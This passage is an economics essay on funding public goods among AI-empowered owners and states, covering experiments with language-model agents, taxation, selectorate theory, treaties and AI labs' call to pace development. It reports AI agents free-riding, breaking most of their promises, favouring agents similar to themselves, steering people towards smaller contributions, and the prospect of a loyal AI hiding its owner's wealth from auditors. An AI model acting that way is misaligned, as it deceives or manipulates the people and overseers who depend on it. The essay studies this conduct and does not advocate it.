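The wager also assumes that distant agents tend to choose as you do. Some might be anticorrelated with you, or might share your reasoning but want the opposite outcome. MacAskill and colleagues answer that it would be a striking coincidence if the two groups cancelled out exactly. But someone who has no idea which group is larger can still expect a net effect of zero, just as an even-money bet on a fair coin has an expected value of zero even though you will either win or lose. The wager therefore works only if there is a positive reason to expect more allies than opponents. MacAskill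 and colleagues argue by induction that, unless you have evidence that you are special, you should expect people like you to act like you.

### What coalitions would buy

The argument for moral public goods applies when owners share some goals and differ on others. Coordination would be unnecessary if all owners had identical values, since they would fund the same things anyway, and useless if their values had nothing in common. The shared goals are not necessarily good.

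A coalition might pay to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be harmful, or to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, which might be worth nothing. In either case, it would be better if the members spent the money on themselves. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. This is less reassuring for people whose idea of a good future few others share.

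People may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit of national benefit 0.01 times as much as a unit of a private project, and a unit of the universal good 0.0001 times as much. The world has ten billion people, including a billion fellow nationalists. If each member contributes one unit, the national coalition is worth 10 million units to the nationalist, and the universal one is worth 1 million. The nationalist would join the universal coalition only if it were more than a hundred times as large as the national one.

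Even a coalition of all humanity might favour human-like minds over others that could flourish more with the same resources. Evidential cooperation might avoid this by including more varied partners, such as aliens. But the civilisations that take part might share mainly the values that helped them survive and grow, and those could be poor guides to what is worth creating.

Shared goals also give a coalition's enemies something to threaten. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. If a billion people share Bob's concern, one threat puts pressure on all of them.

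Forethought doubts that threats would leave a coalition worse off overall by its members' own standards. The danger is greater for people who care more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. If a unit of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good, threats carried out with 1% of all resources could cancel the good done with the other 99%. Forethought says it isn't obvious that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

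## What AI agents do in public goods experiments

Economists have studied free-riding for decades by having people play a simple game for money. Researchers now run the same game with AI agents and with people who take advice from AI.

### The game and how people play it

Suppose seven players each have 20 tokens. Each privately chooses how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all seven, whoever contributed. A player who contributes c therefore ends up with

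20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions)/7

Each token in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, but only about 0.23 comes back to the player who gave it. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes anything. If one player gives nothing while the other six give everything, that player ends up with about 47 and the other six with about 27 each.

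A selfish player gives nothing, but most people give something, usually starting with around half of their tokens and giving less as the rounds go on. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites an average of 37.7% across experiments of this kind. Andreoni's students, who played a five-player version, gave 44% when they saw only their earnings. A common explanation for the decline is that many people give only as long as others do, and cut back when they notice free riders.

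Punishment can stop the decline in cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) summarises the main findings. In 2000 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that cooperation lasts if players can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a group with punishments and rewards and a group without them. Many avoided the group with sanctions at first, but about 93% had chosen it by the end, and free-riding there had almost disappeared. This is a little surprising, because punishing a free rider costs the punisher and benefits the whole group, so a selfish player would leave it to someone else.

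### Whether reasoning makes models free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated Gürerk's experiment with AI agents. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds with the numbers above and chose a group each round. Agents in the group with sanctions got 20 extra tokens. They could use each of these to give another member one token or to take three away. The prompts explained the rules but didn't tell the agents what to aim for.

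The study compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Here a free rider is an agent that gives 5 tokens or fewer:

| Player | Reasoning model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk's experiment) | – | 18.3 | Almost none by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
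| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

The o1-mini agents drifted out of the group with sanctions and eventually gave nothing. One explained that contributing 0 tokens would maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini gave more on average when it reasoned for longer, which doesn't fit the idea that reasoning causes free-riding. (The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini results also come from a single run each.)

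The ordinary models kept cooperation going almost entirely through rewards, whereas Gürerk's participants punished more often than they rewarded. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged because it only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens. GPT-4o never punished anyone and earned the most of any model, about 48 tokens a round out of a possible 52.

Newer models free-ride with or without reasoning. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on four games played once, including a three-player public goods game. All the models, large and small, consistently chose not to cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT 5.2 gave more weight to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. In a control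 game where cooperating was always the best choice, they cooperated every time. Reasoning may therefore make models follow incentives more closely, and the incentive in a public goods game played once is to free-ride.

Cooperation also varies between models and changes quickly between versions, so an owner that upgraded could get an agent that behaved very differently in the same game. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the free-riding problem, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, compared with about 37% for people who play it once. Size explains part of the difference, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Over successive versions, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smallest models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

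The models Affonso tested also differed in how they ended a ten-round game. Gemini 3 Pro usually cooperated until the ninth round and never did in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, so a selfish owner would prefer Gemini's approach.

### What the instructions change

Affonso's high cooperation rates seem to conflict with Tewolde and colleagues' finding that recent models don't cooperate. Repetition probably explains some of the difference, since Affonso's models played for several rounds. The instructions probably matter too, since Affonso's sample prompt gives the rules, the history and a question, while Tewolde and colleagues told their models to pursue selfish goals.

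Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested the effect of instructions in a game about preventing a disaster. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total at least 120, an average of 20 each, the players keep whatever they have left. If the total falls short, there is a stated probability that a disaster destroys everything they have left.

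At zero risk, contributing is a waste. Paying 20 can make sense for a selfish, risk-neutral player only if the risk is at least 50%. At a risk of 90%, for example, a player who pays 20 keeps 20 if the group meets the target, while missing it leaves even a player who paid nothing with an average of 4.

Huynh and colleagues first used a neutrally worded prompt that stated no goal. They then told the models that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". These are the average contributions per player:

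| Model | Zero risk, no goal stated | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Selfish, risk-neutral player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20, if the others pay too |

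When the prompt stated no goal, four of the five models paid to prevent a disaster that couldn't happen. This helped nobody, so concern for the group can't explain it. The models seem to pay an equal share out of habit. When asked separately under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the plan that earned more, but then contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk.

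Telling Claude and Gemini the goal in one sentence removed most of this waste. A very cautious owner might still want to pay 20 to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything, but no owner would want to pay when the risk is zero. So contributions from a model that hasn't been told what its owner wants are weak evidence that owners with aligned AI would fund public goods. An owner who noticed the waste would presumably change the instructions.

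The results are more encouraging at 90% risk, where three of the models paid their share even with a selfish goal, because each payment could affect whether the group reached the target. Human groups playing by the same rules reached the target in only half of their games at that risk.

However, groups that aim for exactly the target miss it if one member skips a single payment. Groups of Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. Qwen usually paid for nine rounds and skipped the tenth. Groups of Claude agents tended to pay slightly more than necessary, so they could still reach the target without Qwen's last payment. Unanimous contracts are also vulnerable to a single lapse.

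### When owners copy whoever earns the most

Owners might also choose their AI, or its instructions, by looking at what has worked for others. To simulate this, Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as computer code, some to serve the user and others to serve the group. In each of 20 rounds, a player could keep one unit or put it into a pool, which the game doubled and shared equally.

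The simulation had 512 users, who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In groups of four, about 40% of users still had group-minded strategies at the end, and the groups achieved 65% of the possible gain. In groups of 64, only 11% of users did, and the groups achieved 4% of the possible gain. Small groups do better partly because some happen to contain only cooperators, who earn enough that others copy them.

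The larger groups also had a weaker incentive to contribute. Each unit put into the pool returns 0.5 to its contributor in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, because the pool is split more ways. With a real public good, each person's benefit doesn't shrink as more people enjoy it. But an owner in the asteroid example got back only 0.005 of each unit it paid, so the bleak result for groups of 64 may be closer to the owners' situation.

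Results also depended on the model. Groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well, because those strategies often contributed before the last round. GPT's selfish strategies produced almost the worst possible result. The simulated users couldn't talk to each other, sign agreements or recognise repeat free-riders, so the simulation mainly shows what happens without institutions.

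Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation, but kept the groups at six agents and varied the population size. When the population was a single group, copying favoured Qwen, which usually gave less than its partners. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if users picked models at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, copying favoured Gemini, which pays exactly its share, at moderate and high risk. This fits Schaffer's finding that selection favours spite more strongly in smaller populations.

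Free-riding can also spread when agents see what others do. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model play for 20 rounds and varied how many of the others' past choices each could see. In a public goods game, the group earned most when agents saw only an anonymous summary of the previous round. More information also tended to lower earnings in a version where the group got nothing unless contributions reached a threshold, but it helped in a game where the agents all gained by coordinating on a shared total.

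This result suggests that publishing who has paid may not encourage others to contribute. But the model, Qwen2.5 7B, is old and weak, and the agents saw only what others had already done. A stronger agent that could verify a binding promise to pay might react quite differently.

### Agreements between agents

Tewolde and colleagues also tested four ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents: repeating the game, showing players one another's record, letting them hand the decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition was much less effective when agents kept changing partners.

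In the public goods game, each of three players has 1 unit, and contributions are multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all three. A player who contributes gives up 1 unit and gets 0.5 back. If the players sign a contract that makes anyone who doesn't contribute transfer 0.3 to each of the others, not contributing saves 0.5 but loses 0.6, so even a selfish player contributes. A mediator could achieve the same result by contributing for all three players if they all delegate to it, and for nobody otherwise.

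The models mostly explained their choices in terms of self-interest, and cooperation became more common when the researchers simulated selection for high earners. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, which had no contracts, selection favoured selfish strategies. This supports the idea that loyal agents will cooperate if they have a way to bind one another. But getting two or three players to sign is much easier than getting a thousand to, and most of the difficulties with voluntary contracts appear in large groups.

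In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents write the terms of their own agreements. Two copies of a model crossed a small board of red and blue squares, spending a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, and each leftover chip earned 5. The agents could promise to spend chips on each other's steps, but nothing forced them to keep their promises.

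Across six models, agents failed to honour about a third of their promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before play began, and a program enforced it. Total earnings rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal 79% of the time, up from 61%.

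The form of the contract mattered. When the agreement was an ordinary conversation between the agents, which another AI interpreted during play, both agents reached the goal only 46% of the time. These agents often turned down trades they still needed, saying the contract already covered them. Agents may therefore need precise terms as well as enforcement.

These agents weren't very good at representing their side. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, enforced contracts for particular squares raised the weaker player's earnings by 68% but had no significant effect on the stronger player's. A faithful negotiator for the stronger player would have asked for something in return. If owners used agents like these to negotiate over asteroid defence, the agents might agree to fund it because they bargain badly, and better agents might hold out for more.

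#### Cooperation with similar agents

Models can also cooperate without a contract when told that the other player is similar to them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models on a prisoner's dilemma played once. In the ordinary version, all of them except GPT-4o, the oldest, almost always defected. The researchers then gave the models a score for how similar the two players were. Six models defected at 0% similarity and cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%.

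Evidential cooperation predicts this pattern. However, the researchers supplied the similarity score, and real agents would have to find out how similar they are. Some models also cooperated when they were told only that a score existed, which is harder to justify.

### People who use AI to decide

For now, owners usually make the final decision themselves. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI advice affects people's contributions. The experiment put 1,283 people into groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player had 10 tokens, and the group needed an average of 6 per player to prevent a flood. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining tokens with a probability of 80%.

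Some players chatted with an AI before making their final choice. The researchers had instructed it to push for either higher or lower contributions, and sometimes to tailor its arguments to the player's attitude towards sharing:

| Advice | Rounds out of 5 that reached the target | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message urging more | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
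| AI urging more | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| AI urging more, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI urging less | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| AI urging less, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The effect of advice to give more faded after the first round, while the effect of advice to give less lasted throughout the game. Møller and colleagues conclude that selfishness may be easier to entrench than cooperation. That could be true, but the selfish AI also gave stronger advice. It usually suggested cutting a contribution by two or three tokens, while the cooperative AI suggested adding about one. The cooperative advice also had less room to improve results, since groups without advice already reached the target three-quarters of the time.

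The selfish advice was bad even for players who cared only about their own earnings. Without advice, groups of five gave 31.5 tokens on average and needed 30 to succeed, so one player giving three fewer could make an average group fail. A player who gives 6 tokens keeps 4 if the group succeeds, while one who gives 3 and causes the group to fail keeps 1.4 on average. Because the AI's job was to lower contributions rather than to help its user earn more, the experiment is closer to a test of manipulation than of loyal advice.

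An ordinary assistant may be more balanced. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a conversation with a participant in a three-person game where each dollar contributed returned 40 cents to the giver. The AI explained that giving nothing would earn the participant the most whatever the others did, but added that it would probably give a moderate amount itself if it also cared about cooperating. The participant gave $1.61. This is only one conversation, but it shows that an adviser can accurately describe the incentive to free-ride without recommending it.

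#### Advisers, coaches and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, where each person valued the colours differently. The study compared the same AI in three roles: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate that acted without asking for approval. People could ignore the AI on any turn.

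Groups with access to delegates gained the most, about 62% of the maximum possible surplus, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier study. Advisers and coaches made little difference, partly because people rewrote or ignored good suggestions. But only 19% of participants wanted the delegate for future games, and 44% preferred the adviser. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is fairly weak, because the advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

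This was a trading game, so neither side could benefit without the other's consent. A delegate that finds better trades makes both parties richer, but in a public goods game it could use the same skill to avoid contributing.

Delegation may help for a different reason: it can commit people to a plan. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which groups succeeded more often when people chose or programmed an agent before the game began. Someone who sets a plan for all ten rounds at the start can't stop contributing in the ninth because another player annoyed them, or in the tenth because nobody can retaliate.

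However, the players in these experiments already belonged to a group that needed their contributions. Owners who can still stay out of such a group could instead use a delegate to commit to refusing.

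## Taxes, treaties and sanctions

The voluntary schemes for asteroid defence were all weak because an owner who stays out still gets the protection. A tax removes the option of staying out. Suppose the thousand owners vote, by simple majority, on a law that would make each of them pay 20. If the law passes, even those who voted no have to pay. If a single vote decides the result, the owner who casts it gains 80 by voting yes. A selfish owner therefore has a reason to vote yes and none to vote no.

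The law is also much sturdier than a unanimous contract, because it can pass despite 499 mistaken or stubborn votes.

Even after a tax passes, each owner would still like to evade it. If the tax is 20 and auditors catch one evader in ten, a selfish owner pays only if the penalty, including the unpaid tax, is above 200. If AI auditors catch nine in ten, a penalty of 23 is enough. A loyal AI might look for ways to hide its owner's wealth, so the auditors would need AI about as good as the owners have.

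### Charging each owner what the good is worth to it

A tax can make people pay for things they don't want. In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl described an ideal arrangement that avoids this. Each owner pays its own price per unit of the public good. The prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at those prices every owner wants the same amount.

Suppose a unit costs 6. One more unit is worth 8 − G to A and 4 − G/2 to B, where G is the amount they already have. These values add up to 6 when G is 4, so four units is the efficient amount. The table compares Lindahl's prices with an equal split:

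| | Price per unit | Units the owner wants | Net gain from four units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Lindahl price | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B, Lindahl price | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A, equal split | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| B, equal split | 3 | 2 | 0 |

At Lindahl's prices, both owners would vote for four units. If they split the cost equally, A wants five units and B wants two. If they buy the five that A wants, B pays 15 for units that are worth only 13.75 to it.

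However, the government has to know what the good is worth to each owner. If B claims to value every unit half as much as it really does, the government buys 3.2 units and charges B 1.2 for each. B's net gain rises from 4 to 6.4, while A's falls from 8 to about 5.1.

Governments tax things they can measure, such as income and property. This can come close to Lindahl's ideal if owners differ in wealth but have the same tastes. With the utility function from the N-owner example, ln x + a ln G with a = 0.1, every owner pays one-eleventh of their wealth at Lindahl's prices. This is equivalent to a flat wealth tax of about 9%, which also leaves every owner's share of total wealth unchanged.

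Differences in taste are harder to deal with. Suppose 800 owners value Earth's asteroid defence system at 125 each, and the other 200 keep all their property on Mars and value the system at nothing. Lindahl's scheme would charge the first group 25 each and the second group nothing. A tax of 20 on everyone would pass easily and pay for the system, but the 200 would get nothing for their money. A government could exempt them after checking where their property is, but it can't easily check whether someone who claims not to care about basic research is telling the truth.

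Forethought points out that a minority can end up paying taxes for goods it doesn't care about, while the goods it wants go unfunded because too few voters share its preferences.

### One government or several

In Forethought's analysis of moral public goods, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor accept taxation despite this drawback. They would prefer a system in which any group could fund the goods it valued without charging anyone else, but doubt that voluntary contracts can deliver one. They therefore favour a future in which many people share the wealth and one or a few governments can tax it. They warn against giving individuals total control over their own resources, and against a world of millions of independent polities that nobody can compel to contribute.

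They also considered social norms, under which people contribute to win praise or avoid disapproval. They think this works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, which may be too small for global public goods. People can also win praise for contributing to the wrong causes, and a norm that sets contributions too high or too low is hard to renegotiate.

How many governments would be too many? Suppose k equal governments each tax their own citizens and ignore everyone else. By the same reasoning as for individual owners, they supply a fraction (1 + a)/(k + a) of the efficient amount. With a = 0.1, this gives:

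| Number of governments | Fraction of the efficient amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 200 | 0.5% |

Without cooperation, even two governments would leave about half of the good unbought. Underprovision is less of a problem for goods worth many times their cost. With up to four equal governments, each would be willing to pay for the whole asteroid defence system if the others refused, just as the owner with a quarter of all wealth would be. Two governments should also find it easier to make a deal than a thousand owners, since each knows the deal would fail if it refused.

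### Why leaders would spend the money on public goods

A government that can tax could also give the money to its friends. Goldstein and Salib argue that leaders of democracies have a selfish reason not to. They use selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003.

The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the leader needs. A monarch might need half of a small nobility, while a democratic leader needs about half of the voters. An autocrat may need only a few people out of a large selectorate, so a supporter who asks for too much is easy to replace.

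Suppose a leader has 20,000 in tax revenue, and can either buy asteroid defence or hand out the money to supporters:

| Supporters the leader needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of the defence to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 501 | about 40 | 100 |

A leader with ten supporters does best to bribe them, but a leader with 501 can keep them happy more cheaply by providing the defence system. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this would stop working in the far future, even if electorates and budgets become vastly larger.

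The theory gives leaders a reason to buy only what their own supporters enjoy, and a leader's winning coalition doesn't include foreigners or future generations. The theory may therefore be better at explaining why democracies build roads than how they would fund existential security.

#### If votes follow wealth

AI could shrink the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. Goldstein and Salib consider a democracy in which every AI gets a vote. Copying an AI is cheap, and its creator can shape its preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power would control the most votes. They say this would break the mechanism that makes leaders provide public goods.

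They suggest that the law could deny the vote to AIs that serve a particular person, since those votes would only duplicate that person's own. It could also cap the total share of votes that AIs cast, or limit how fast AIs reproduce. Under the first rule, none of the thousand owners' aligned AIs could vote.

Wealth can also buy influence in other ways. Suppose ten owners with 51% of all wealth effectively choose the leader. If asteroid defence is worth 100 to every owner, the ten together gain only 1,000 from it and would rather have the 20,000. But if its value to each owner is proportional to their wealth, the ten gain 51,000 and choose the defence. A government run by the rich might therefore still protect property against disasters, but it would be more likely to neglect goods whose value to the rich doesn't grow with their wealth, such as public health.

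#### If rulers stop needing their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states which get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits will have little reason to represent their citizens. Some oil states show this pattern, since their rulers can sell oil without needing much from the public.

Goldstein and Salib answer that the theory behind this comparison applies to states whose money comes from abroad and that need few people to collect it. If private citizens own the AIs, the government depends on their taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production. Norway has a lot of oil, and its government still answers to voters. Even if one company owned all the AI labour, a majority of voters could tax the company heavily or take it over.

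This is a good reply as long as elections still decide who rules. A ruler whose own AI could collect taxes, police the streets and fight wars might need almost nobody's support. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents may have goals of their own, which would bring them into conflict with such a ruler. But if alignment succeeds, the ruler's AI would do what the ruler wants, so this conflict wouldn't arise.

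They also appeal to the threat of revolt. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, rich elites extend the vote because the poor wouldn't otherwise believe that redistribution will last once the danger of revolution has passed. If AI ends that danger, elites lose this reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons could make ordinary citizens more dangerous to the state. That may be true, but a world in which many citizens have such weapons needs far more existential security than ours does.

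### Treaties without an enforcer

Nobody can tax states, so free-riding returns when the owners are countries. Other countries can impose sanctions on a free rider, but punishment is itself a public good, as it was in the laboratory games.

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) analyzed which treaties could last under these conditions. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists had earlier used the same test to study cartels, in which each firm is tempted to sell more than it promised.

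The earlier emissions treaty, which four countries joined while the rest stayed out, passes this test. McEvoy, in *Not It*, shows that in models of this kind the only stable treaty is the smallest one that pays for its members. If there are ten countries, and each can make one cut in pollution that is worth 1 to every country, the results depend on what a cut costs the country that makes it:

| Cost of a cut | Countries that join | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten cut |
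|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten countries join only when there is hardly anything to gain. Barrett reached a similarly gloomy conclusion with a more general model. A treaty with many signatories may therefore require little of them.

McEvoy also tested what happens when people decide one after another. Students in groups of ten had a fixed time to join a coalition or opt out, and could see what the others had chosen. In theory, players should rush to opt out, because that leaves the remaining players to bear the cost. When a coalition needed three members, it formed in 96% of rounds, and most of the first decisions were to join. When it needed six, it formed in only 62%, and most first decisions were to opt out.

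AI agents could opt out of a treaty within a fraction of a second after it opens. This would reward whoever had the fastest agent, unless the organisers made everyone decide at the same time or drew lots.

### Clubs that penalise outsiders

A treaty can keep more members if they penalize countries that stay out. When a cut costs a country 5.5 and brings it a benefit of 1, a country that leaves gains 4.5 if the others keep cutting. Suppose each member also restricts trade with outsiders in a way that costs every outsider 0.6. If all ten countries are members, one that leaves loses 5.4 from the other nine's restrictions. This is more than the 4.5 it would gain, so it stays.

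The sanctions are much weaker when the club is small. With six members, an outsider loses only 3.6 from sanctions, which is too little to make it join, so the treaty can get stuck at six. Once there are eight members, the last two gain by joining. A treaty like this therefore needs a way to get past the early stage, such as a rule that it takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it.

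Nordhaus proposed such a club for the climate in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. He found that hardly any cooperation was stable without penalties, but that a tariff of a few per cent could support a large club at a carbon price of $25 a ton. At $100 a ton, it was much harder for tariffs to outweigh the savings from staying out.

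Unlike most punishments, tariffs can benefit the country that imposes them, if it is a large importer. They lower the price foreign sellers receive and raise revenue, so treaty members have less reason to leave the punishing to others. But the possible gain also gives countries a motive to abuse tariffs, and outsiders may retaliate.

#### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The best example of a treaty backed by trade penalties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and the ozone layer is recovering.

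Self-interest explains much of the Montreal Protocol's success. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites estimates that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it almost $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The benefits would be nearly $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part. The paper also cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits.

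Other countries had weaker reasons to act alone, but several features of the treaty encouraged them to join. Members banned trade with non-members in the chemicals and in some products that contained them. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. From 1990 rich countries also paid the extra costs of poorer ones. It also helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and that substitutes were being developed.

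Climate treaties have lacked most of these advantages. The whole economy depends on fossil fuels, and neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the 2015 Paris Agreement used trade penalties against countries that stayed out. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and it left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

#### Charges that leave little to gain from staying out

Two recent policies use a cleverer method than a simple penalty. If a country refuses to collect a tax, other countries collect it instead.

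The European Union's carbon border charge applies to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge took effect in January 2026, though importers buy the first certificates in February 2027. It initially covers only 2.5% of the emissions in these goods and is due to cover all of them by 2034. Britain has scheduled its own version for January 2027.

Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid. Suppose a ton of emissions costs €70 in Europe. Europe collects €70 if the exporting country charges nothing and €40 if it charges €30. The exporting country can therefore keep some or all of the revenue by setting its own carbon price. But this applies only to goods it sells to Europe, so the charge is a weaker incentive than Nordhaus's tariff on all imports. Its main purpose is to stop industries moving abroad to avoid Europe's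 carbon price.

The global minimum tax works the same way. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% on their profits in every country. If a tax haven charges 5%, the company's home country can collect the other 10%. The tax haven then gains little by undercutting other countries, and several low-tax countries, including Ireland and Singapore, have introduced top-up taxes of their own.

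The United States showed that a large country can get most of what it wants by threatening to retaliate, although the global minimum tax survives. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the tax deal had no force in the United States, and Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the deal to American companies. Congress dropped the proposal after the other G7 countries agreed to an exemption. In January 2026 the wider group of countries adopted rules that free American multinationals from the main cross-border charges, but other countries can still apply their domestic top-up taxes to the companies' local subsidiaries.

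Trade penalties might also become ineffective if AI made large economies self-sufficient. Goldstein and Salib argue that trade would still be valuable. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and both would gain by trading even if each only wanted as many resources as possible. If they are right, exclusion from trade would still hurt, though an owner with a very large and varied economy would have less to lose than one with a small economy.

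### Rivals who ask for a common limit

In the debate over the pace of AI development, companies have asked governments to set rules that bind them all. If slower progress makes a catastrophe less likely, everyone benefits, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 people signed it, including Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Nolan (2026), they asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

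Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. American companies and policymakers also feared that a slowdown by the United States would let China take the lead.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step needs government help partly because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally treats an agreement among rivals to limit output as a cartel.

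#### What one company gives up alone

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. They cover risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

An essay by Anthropic's CEO allows an unusual comparison between what a company does voluntarily and what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the law he suggested would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The voluntary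 wait is about a fifth as long. Anthropic describes it as an experiment and may lengthen it, but the gap is what one would expect if fear of its rivals keeps the company from waiting longer.

Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So some owners contribute more than the simplest public-goods model predicts, though Anthropic also benefits directly from more secure and reliable AI models.

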